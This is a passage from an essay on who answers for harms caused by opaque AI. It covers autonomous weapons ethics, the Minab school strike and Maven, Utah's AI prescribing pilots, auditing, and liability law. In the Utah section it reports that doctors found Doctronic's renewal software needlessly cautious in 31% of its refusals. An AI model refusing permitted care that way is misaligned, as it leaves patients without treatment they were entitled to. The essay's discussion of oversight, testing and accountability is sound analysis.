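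Waymo's record may also be good because its engineers are better. Cruise's crashes were visible too, and its robotaxis drove on some of the same streets, but in October 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about what happened. If the table included Cruise instead of Waymo, it would have no opaque commercial system with a good record, and the comparison would seem to show that such systems are dangerous.

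The choice of cases can skew any conclusion drawn from only five. Four of these became well known because something went wrong, or because people thought it had. Hospitals and insurers use many systems that nobody has written about, and some may work very well while others may be killing people unnoticed. The five systems also do quite different jobs under different rules, so a plane's software may be more dangerous than a liver score for reasons unrelated to who owns it. None is a complex black box run by a public body for no profit, which would be the most useful comparison with Waymo.

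A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Waymo shows that an opaque commercial system can have a good record on injuries, and the liver score shows that a readable public one can be unfair. To estimate how much danger opacity usually adds, researchers would need to study many systems, chosen before anyone knew how they would perform. They could compare deaths at hospitals that use a secret sepsis model with deaths at similar hospitals that use a published one, which would be a fairer test than comparing planes with liver scores.

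## Who answers for a death, and the case of weapons

Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, and prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The court could blame Vasquez because she had been distracted, but if the car had been driving itself with nobody on board, there might have been no one to blame.

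### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would cause such harms. One can set out the argument like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. When a learning system causes a harm, its makers and users may have been unable to foresee or control what it did.
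3. In such cases, nobody is to blame.

People ordinarily hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. That makes sense for a conventional program, because a programmer wrote every instruction. Nobody writes a neural network that way, and some networks keep learning after their makers sell them. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't close, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

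The second step is weaker than it looks, because people can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing a particular one. Managers who disabled a car's emergency braking could have predicted that it might hit someone, even though nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would fail to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian that evening.

### Sparrow's programmer, commander and machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something we would normally call a war crime. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers clearly trying to surrender. The aircraft isn't malfunctioning, and may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

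Sparrow doesn't think the programmers are to blame, because they designed the weapon to make its own choices and may have warned the army that it could choose badly. Blaming the commander seems unfair too. Sparrow objects that officers would sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). That leaves the machine, but it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

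Sparrow adds that an army can fight justly only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. Since he thinks we can't do this when an autonomous weapon kills, he concludes that using one would be unethical.

This condition seems too strict if it applies to every death. A shell may explode early because of a flaw that no inspection would have found, and kill a farmer. Nobody is at fault for his death, but it doesn't make the army's conduct unjust. A more plausible condition is that an army mustn't choose a way of fighting that predictably leaves many wrongful deaths with nobody to answer for them.

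The argument also applies only to weapons that choose their own targets. When an officer approves each target, the officer is the obvious person to blame. But an officer who has a few seconds to decide and no information except what the software shows may have little more control than the commander in Sparrow's argument.

### Blame for the decision to deploy

One reply is that people can be to blame for using a system they knew they couldn't predict. Suppose testers find that a weapon attacks civilians by mistake on one mission in 1,000. A commander who sends it on 200 missions has an 18% chance of at least one such attack. She can't predict which mission will go wrong, but she knows the risk. If another weapon would have achieved the same goal at a tenth of the risk, she is to blame for choosing this one.

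If nobody has tested a weapon, the commander who uses it doesn't know the risk, but that is a poor excuse because she could have refused to use it until somebody had. So opacity can make a commander more blameworthy, as long as she had a real choice. If the developer hid bad test results from her, most of the blame belongs to the developer.

This reply justifies blaming someone for taking the risk, but not for the death. Two commanders who take the same unjustified risk are equally reckless, even if only one of them kills anyone. If the risk was justified, the reply gives no grounds for blame. A surgeon whose patient dies of a known and rare complication may have done nothing wrong, and the same can be true of a hospital that relied on a well-tested algorithm. If so, nobody has escaped blame for the death.

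The reply works less well when many people are each slightly careless. Engineers might train a system on too few pictures of villages, an official might skim the test report, and the commander might assume that someone else has read it. Perhaps none of them was careless enough to deserve punishment for a death. Large organisations had this problem long before AI. Boeing had it too, but investigators could at least work out which decisions had made its MCAS flight-control software dangerous. With an opaque system, they may be unable to tell whether more pictures of villages would have prevented the death.

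### Accepting responsibility in advance

Armies already have a way of dividing responsibility among many people. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. Generals decide what soldiers may do and how well to train and supervise them, and they can be to blame if those decisions lead to crimes, even though they don't pull the trigger themselves. Officers could answer in the same way for the limits they set on a machine.

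Others have suggested that a senior officer or a minister could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of holding a powerful job. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. If a mother offers to serve her son's prison sentence, a judge who accepts has punished an innocent person. An official's signature approving a weapon is only a formality if the official hasn't seen the test results and has no power to reject it.

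Signing can still do some good beforehand. A general who expects to lose her career if the weapon kills civilians has a strong reason to ask for the test results. If she can also refuse the weapon, she deserves some of the blame if she accepts it carelessly. So assigning someone responsibility in advance makes them truly blameworthy only if they also have information and authority.

Without them, blame may fall on whoever has the least power. Uber had in effect assigned responsibility in advance by putting a safety driver in the car. Vasquez was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber had left one person to watch software drive for hours, a task people are known to do badly.

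### Payment from those who profit

One argument for strict liability is that a company that profits from putting strangers at risk should pay when someone dies, even if nobody did anything wrong. This argument suits opaque systems well because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen what the system would do.

Compensation gives families money without assigning blame. If a robotaxi fleet earns $100 million a year and kills four people, and the company pays each family $12 million, it still has $52 million left. The families are better off than with nothing, but the company hasn't admitted wrongdoing and can treat the payments as a normal cost of business. Some families would rather have an apology and an honest account of what happened.

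Requiring payment for a death also works much better with companies than with armies, because a commander makes no money from a strike and a state that bombs a foreign town can usually prevent the victims from suing it.

### Killing for the right reasons

Unlike driving software, which has failed at its task if it kills someone, a weapon that kills may have done exactly what its makers intended. Some philosophers therefore object to autonomous weapons even if someone would answer for every mistake.

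Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser give two such objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue first that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules. For example, the laws of war forbid attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage, but no formula determines how much harm is excessive.

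Neural networks may partly escape this objection, since they learn from examples instead of a written rule. A network might learn to match the judgements of experienced officers quite well. But nobody could read what it had learned, and it might have learned to use something irrelevant that happened to accompany those judgements, as the X-ray network did with the word "portable".

Their other objection would apply even to a machine that always made the right choice. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys all the rules and shoots only lawful targets. Many people would still think it wrong to send him, because he kills for terrible reasons. A machine doesn't hate anyone, but it can't act for good reasons either, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think this also counts against sending it.

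In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard rejects both this argument and Sparrow's. He thinks they incoherently assume that the machine makes a genuine decision but can't be responsible for it. If the machine really decides, it should be able to answer for the decision. If it doesn't, then people made the decision when they built the weapon and sent it out, and we can ask about their reasons.

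The racist soldier also isn't a very close comparison. One good reason to keep him out of the army is that he will probably break the rules when nobody is watching. A machine without hatred doesn't pose that danger. And many human soldiers fight for reasons that have little to do with justice. A conscript may shoot only because he is afraid of prison. Kant's shopkeeper treated his customers fairly for selfish reasons. Similarly, it is hard to see why an enemy soldier is worse off when lawfully fired on by a machine than by the conscript.

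### Dignity and the record of human soldiers

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some limited settings is stronger than critics admit. A battle between submarines, for example, endangers few civilians. But he still thinks that letting robots kill without direct human oversight fails to respect the enemy's humanity. Soldiers can at least recognise that an enemy is a person and decide that they have to kill him anyway, but when a robot selects him, nobody has considered him.

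Jenkins and Purves, two of the philosophers behind the argument from right reasons, disagree with Sparrow. In their reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), they argue that using weapons we already accept shows no more respect for the people killed than using autonomous weapons does. An artillery crew that fires at a grid reference never sees the people it kills. If that is permissible, the lack of a personal decision about each victim can't be what makes autonomous weapons wrong. Sparrow could answer that artillery is disrespectful too, but then he would be objecting to much of modern warfare.

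The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might treat civilians better than soldiers do. Soldiers who are frightened or want revenge sometimes commit atrocities. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it could wait to see whether an approaching figure is armed. It could also report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. If machines broke the laws of war less often, innocent people would die because we refused to use them. London makes a similar argument about accurate medical software.

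Arkin's claim is about what machines might achieve, and the evidence from early military AI isn't encouraging. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm when American forces began using it for strikes in Somalia, and harm increased. The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes there around the same time, in 2017, so the increase may have had other causes. People also chose the targets, whereas Arkin has in mind robots that follow the laws of war by themselves.

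Using a system more can also cancel out gains in safety, as could happen with cheap robotaxi rides. An army that hits the wrong target in 2% of 1,000 strikes makes 20 mistakes. If better software halves the error rate but lets the army carry out 3,000 strikes, the army makes 30. Whether the extra strikes are worthwhile depends on what they achieve, which the software's accuracy doesn't measure.

### The school in Minab

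On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died. Later reports put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Air Force Times reports that the school was once inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

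American forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also worked out which unit was best placed to attack each target, and how. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that Maven can suggest targets and cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help.

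None of this shows that Maven selected the school. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had.

Officials have said little in public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an interviewer in March that the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to say whether AI had been involved. Members of Congress say a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation's report in April, and that Central Command has kept it ever since, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November.

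Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven was also reportedly using Anthropic's language model, Claude. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, though he said that a human makes the final decision. Armies may let a supplier see very little of how they use its product, so even an honest developer may be unable to vouch for it.

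Most of what we know about the causes comes from officials who described findings that the Pentagon hasn't published. In March, they told *The New York Times* that officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. *Futurism* reports that they called the strike "human error", whatever part AI had played. *The New York Times* (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but didn't directly create targets. According to other reports, which *The Decoder* repeats, it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

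According to a later *Los Angeles Times* account relayed by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note about it. The people choosing targets never saw the note, because the relevant computer systems weren't connected.

In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that found four contributing causes of the strike on an Iranian school: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) reports these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates them by naming only AI. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French article on the same review, identifies the AI as Maven.

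### Old data and fast decisions

Officials could be right to blame both outdated intelligence and overreliance on AI. People made the mistake about the building before the war, and software that speeds up planning may then have left reviewers less time to discover it. One officer reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, and twenty officers dividing the work would have about 29 minutes. The military prepares many targets long before a war, so reviewers can build on earlier work, but a target that was correct years ago needs to be checked again.

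A second check also catches fewer errors when it relies on the same information as the first. Suppose a reviewer and a computer system each miss 10% of wrong targets. If their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong targets get past both. If both rely on the same outdated record, they will tend to miss the same ones, and close to 10% will get through. An officer may feel reassured when Maven's output matches the target list, even though the software has only repeated the list.

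Albergotti's sources draw nearly the opposite lesson, saying that AI was unlikely to have made this error and that software comparing old satellite images with new ones might have spotted the wall. Central Command seems to agree. It has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. That could help if the software uses new images and not just the old records. But if investigators are right that people relied too heavily on AI, more AI won't be enough unless people also have time to question the results.

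If the reports are accurate, Minab isn't a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because officers could have foreseen that an old record might be wrong and could have checked it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require whatever software an army uses. There may well be people to blame, but the public can't identify them because the Pentagon has kept the evidence secret, and research on neural networks wouldn't change that.

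### What states and arms suppliers gain

A robotaxi company whose car hits a child in California has to deal with her parents, the police, the press and a regulator that can stop it from operating. The parents in Minab can't vote in American elections, take their business elsewhere or, in practice, sue. The state that killed their children also investigates the strike and decides what to publish. So a state may face less pressure over the deaths of foreigners than a company does over deaths in the places where it operates, even though the state earns nothing from its weapons.

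States have reasons to avoid killing civilians. Many soldiers and voters care about it, atrocities can strengthen the enemy, and wasted missiles are expensive. But governments also want to win quickly and lose few of their own soldiers, and they can't be sure a rival will accept slower decisions. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, says armies use these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Iran was hit by about 13,000 strikes in the first month of the war and was still fighting many months later.

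Arms suppliers respond to what these governments want. In his commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson notes that the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding, in March, within weeks of the Minab strike. He objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike that seriously harms civilians. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for €480 million, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026).

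A large army can check a supplier's claims more easily than a hospital that buys diagnostic software. It can test the product on its own data, demand the supplier's records and refuse to pay without them, so the supplier has less chance to exaggerate. But the army will test mainly for what it cares about. If it wants speed, its tests may show that the software is fast but reveal little about how often it proposes a school as a target.

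A supplier with its own standards may not be able to change this. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a public dispute early in 2026. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI and that this had no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If he is right, a company that refuses some uses of its product may lose the contract without preventing those uses.

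The buyer's priorities can also change for the better. According to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), Palantir has begun to emphasise protecting civilians as it prepares for a divided Washington. This may be marketing, but if Congress made future funding depend on evidence that Maven reduces civilian deaths, Palantir would have a good commercial reason to produce such evidence and to make it look favourable.

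### The agreement in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin working out international rules for weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human control. They have until 2028, but they did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel, all large weapons producers, opposed them.

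The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

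ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the UN had hoped for a binding deal this year. Activists complained that countries had merely agreed to keep talking about weapons already in limited use.

Rules on human control would address Sparrow's worry only if they specified what the human must know and be able to do. A rule that only required an officer to approve each target would provide someone to blame, but that officer might have 86 seconds to decide and an outdated record to rely on. Such a rule would probably not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because by all accounts people approved it.

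Some observers and former military officials want willing countries to negotiate in a different forum, where no single state has a veto. Governments did this with landmines and agreed on a ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it.

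## What would make such decisions acceptable

The University of Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model already had the patient records and had nothing to lose from a bad result. The fourth premise of the argument against black boxes requires this kind of evidence. A checker is independent if it loses nothing by reporting a failure and can get evidence that the developer hasn't selected. To protect anyone, it must also be able to stop or change the system, or have the attention of someone who can. Most proposed safeguards for opaque systems meet only some of these conditions.

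### Testing in four phases

In *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, the statistician Spiegelhalter (2020) distinguishes claims made by an algorithm, such as "this patient has an 8% risk of dying", from claims made about it, such as "its predictions are accurate". A doctor has little reason to believe the 8% without good evidence that the predictions are accurate, and developers usually supply that evidence themselves. Spiegelhalter proposes testing algorithms in four phases, as companies test new drugs.

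| Phase | New drug | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety in a small number of people | Accuracy on stored cases |
| 2 | Early signs of benefit, and the best way to use it | Comparison with human experts, and tests of how people use it |
| 3 | Randomised comparison with existing treatment | Controlled trials of what happens to people |
| 4 | Watching for side effects after sale | Watching for problems in routine use |

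The accuracy figures Epic gave for its sepsis model belong to phase 1. The MetroHealth trial, which measured how soon patients got antibiotics, belongs to phase 3.

In *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines*, the philosopher Véliz (2021) explains why phase 3 randomised trials matter. A prediction can cause the outcome it predicts, and records then seem to confirm it. A randomised trial can reveal this by comparing people whose treatment the algorithm influenced with similar people whose treatment it didn't.

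Even a large trial will miss errors that kill one patient in 50,000, so phase 4 has to find them. Software also changes more often than drugs do. A hospital that installs an update may be using a version that has not gone through the first three phases, but repeating all three for every update would discourage developers from fixing known faults. A sensible compromise is to rerun the stored cases after every update and repeat the trial only after large changes, though somebody other than the developer should decide what counts as large.

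### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes creams for mild or moderate acne. This is hardly a life-and-death decision, but a regulator could use the pilot's three stages for one. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages. In the first, two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The software then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews each case afterwards, at least once a week. In the last stage a doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the software passed to a person.

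To reach the next stage, the software must agree with doctors 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. These conditions could stop the company, but they are better at catching common errors than rare ones. If the software seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, it would still have a 61% chance of seriously harming none of 500. Finding no serious harm in 500 patients may be good enough for acne creams, whose risks doctors know well, but it would be weak evidence for a system that adjusts heart medication.

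Utah's earlier pilot, which began in January, has higher stakes. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals immediately and the next 1,000 afterwards.

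Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor didn't approve, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the time.

The 97% is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose two doctors each approve 91% of renewals at random, without reading them. For about 99% of renewals (1 − 0.09²), at least one doctor would approve. Asking for a second opinion only after a refusal can raise the approval rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send some of the approved cases to a second doctor.

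Doctronic's own doctors carried out these reviews. The state has since begun an independent review, as the fourth premise requires, and its results will matter more. The doctors also thought the software was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and a company founder said Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more. That could help patients, but a company that wants customers has more reason to correct needless refusals than dangerous approvals.

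### Who checks the checker

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot, complaining that it had learned of the pilot only after it had started. The board argued that doctors use renewals to look for side effects and adjust doses. State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand, and that the state had no interest in any company's profits. Officials and the board have since set up a joint working group.

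The state has no financial stake, which is an advantage over relying on a developer's own testing. But regulators can come to depend in other ways on the companies they oversee. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it chose Utah partly because the state was friendly to technology, and that it had also talked to regulators in Arizona. If companies can choose among states, a state that wants pilots has a reason not to set the strictest rules.

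Private auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they inspect also hires them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

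Regulators could assign and pay the testers of medical software in the same way. Pollution is easier to measure than missed diagnoses, so the improvement might be smaller, but the experiment shows that who hires the auditor can matter a great deal.

### Lives lost while waiting

Testing delays benefits as well as harms. Doctronic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because they don't take prescribed medicine, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths a year. If automatic renewals prevented a tenth of them, delaying a national release by twelve weeks for testing would lead to about 865 more deaths.

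The calculation uses the seller's figures and assumes that the software works, which the test is meant to establish. Suppose the software has an 80% chance of saving 3,750 lives in its first year and a 20% chance of causing 10,000 deaths before anyone notices. Releasing it immediately would save 1,000 lives on average. If twelve weeks of testing would reliably reveal which was true, waiting would save about 2,300.

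If the chance of disaster were 2%, an immediate release would do slightly better. So the objection is sometimes right, especially for systems that closely resemble ones with a good record. Staged release reduces the harm from waiting because the first patients benefit during the test, and regulators can end a trial early if the results are very good.

### Opening the records

Disclosure allows people to check a system without needing the developer to cooperate in a test. In March 2026 the digital rights group EFF (2026) sued the agency that runs Medicare for records about its use of AI to evaluate requests for care in several states. EFF warns that such software could delay or deny necessary treatment and discriminate between patients. Under the program, known as WISeR, Medicare pays technology companies a share of the money it saves when they prevent care it considers wasteful, so they gain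 from a refusal whether or not the patient needed the treatment. Clinicians must confirm refusals, but the public can't tell how much that protects patients without knowing how often the clinicians overrule the software.

EFF could sue because the law gives people a right to government records. Private insurers have no similar duty to release theirs, so the families suing UnitedHealth have had to rely on a judge to order disclosure. Even the law on government records exempts trade secrets.

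Companies have a fair argument for keeping some things secret, because a competitor could copy a model whose parameters were public, and then few companies would pay to develop one. Patients gain little from seeing those parameters anyway. It helps them more to know how often the model was wrong, for which groups and on whose data, and publishing those results gives away little that a competitor could copy. Regulators could also let auditors examine the model itself under a duty of confidentiality.

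If developers know the exact cases in a test, they can train their software to answer those and little else. Testers should therefore publish the results but keep the cases secret until new ones replace them.

### Making the company pay

Lawsuits give developers a reason to act on what they know, even when regulators give them none. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, while its driver bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

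The verdict shows that a family can win without anyone tracing a decision through a neural network. The lawyers could instead argue about people's choices, such as where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot and what it told them about the system. But the evidence still depended partly on the company. The Associated Press reported that the families' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from just before the crash, which an expert later recovered from the car. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

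The verdict came more than six years after the crash and may not stand. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a report by the American site Electrek, describes a brief filed on 9 July by the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's $43 million, the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million. A Florida senator's bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in March but could return.

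The European Union is making it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim for harm caused by a defect without proving that anyone was careless. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If proof is excessively difficult because a product is technically complex, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its connection to the harm, is likely, and the company then has to prove otherwise.

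This addresses the advantage that opacity gave the company that skipped its $50 million tests. That company expected families to have a 50% chance of proving a fault. If its other assumptions stayed the same, that chance would have to rise to about 86% before the company ran the tests, so even a large improvement might not be enough.

The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. If a state is late, families may have to argue their case under the older rules. The directive also can't help a family that never learns software was involved. It may make some developers pay for deaths they didn't cause, because it can be as hard for an honest company to prove that a complex system worked properly as it is for a family to prove that it failed.

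### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. It classes many medical devices as high-risk, along with software for emergency triage and for pricing life and health insurance. Developers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and automatic logs, and tell deployers how accurate the systems are. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, and it leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle rules.

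The logs could be especially valuable, because they would at least show investigators of the sepsis case in Ibrahim and Hudson's example what data the software had received and when. But the Act provides less independent oversight than its list of duties suggests. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, developers assess their own compliance. Outside bodies inspect many medical devices, but manufacturers choose and pay those bodies, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors.

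Ibrahim and Hudson find a different gap in British rules, which focus more on accuracy and data quality than on whether anyone could investigate a particular harm. Their sepsis software could pass the existing tests and still leave doctors unable to explain what went wrong.

The duties for triage and insurance software were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies can reasonably ask to see the standards before they have to meet them, but until the duties apply, patients have to rely on older laws that weren't written for systems that learn.

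### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin would rather reduce the number of black boxes than inspect them. She proposes banning any black box that an interpretable model could match. The seller would be responsible for finding out whether such a model exists, and she suggests treating the sale of an unnecessary black box as false advertising. Her weaker proposal would allow the sale but require the seller to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The seller would then have to try those methods, and buyers could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the opacity.

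Rudin's ban amounts to compulsory disclosure for systems that are opaque only because they are secret. Publishing the weights of Epic's original sepsis model, for example, would have produced an interpretable model with exactly the same accuracy. The ban would not affect Microsoft's diagnostic system unless somebody built an interpretable alternative.

Rudin accepts that too broad a ban could discourage companies from developing useful systems. It is also hard to tell whether two models perform equally well. Suppose each is tested on its own sample of 1,000 patients and is right about 90% of the time. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of two or three percentage points, yet a real difference of two points in detecting a fatal disease would mean 100 more missed cases among 5,000 patients who have it. Testing both models on the same patients would help, but regulators would still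 have to decide how large a difference justifies opacity.

The reporting rule avoids that decision, but a company that wants to sell its black box has an incentive to build a poor interpretable model for comparison. Rudin thinks the risk of public criticism would make companies careful, but critics need the data to show that a better model was possible. A regulator could give the data to several university teams, with patients' identities protected, and compare the company's product with the best model they produce.

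### Fixed limits around an opaque component

Engineers can also constrain an opaque system with limits that people can read. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at Mobileye, a company that sells driver-assistance technology, propose such limits for cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They put the death rate for human driving at about one per million hours and assume that society will accept driverless cars only if the rate falls to one per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

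A test of that length isn't practical, and it would still be too short. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per billion hours would take about 90 billion miles without a death. The human figure is also rough, since it is about three times the rate Kalra and Paddock used.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want to prove that a car's decisions never cause a crash. Their rules define, for example, how far a car must stay behind the one in front. If both are travelling at the same speed, a simplified version is

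safe distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*B*

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the rear car's response time, *b* is the braking it can guarantee and *B* is the hardest braking expected of the car in front. At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), with a response time of half a second, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8, the distance is 10 + 50 − 25 = 35 metres. A neural network can plan the journey however it likes, but simple software overrules it if the gap becomes too small.

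Anyone can check this rule, and regulators can choose its assumptions. If they expected the car in front to brake harder, at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the required distance would rise to 40 metres. But the guarantee covers only crashes that are the car's fault under the rules. If the car hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van, whether it is at fault depends on the running speed assumed for children.

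The rules also work only if the car correctly identifies what is around it. Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg but failed to identify her correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using separate sensing systems, so that one can detect what another misses. If two systems each make a dangerous mistake about once in 32,000 hours, and their mistakes are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which is the target. Testers could check each system with roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But if even 1% of the mistakes have a shared cause, such as heavy fog, joint failures would be more than 300 times as common as the target.

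Nine years later, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed systems that learn to turn sensor data directly into driving plans and found that most published work shows better test results but not formal guarantees. Guan and colleagues expect practical cars to need limits like Mobileye's, with a separate layer checking each plan the network proposes. Limits that are too strict may make the car freeze in traffic or brake so suddenly that someone hits it from behind, while limits that are too loose catch few bad plans. Guan and colleagues want developers to report how often the safety layer overrides the network, because frequent corrections may mean the layer is hiding poor driving. The survey covers published research, so robotaxi companies may have better methods that they keep to themselves.

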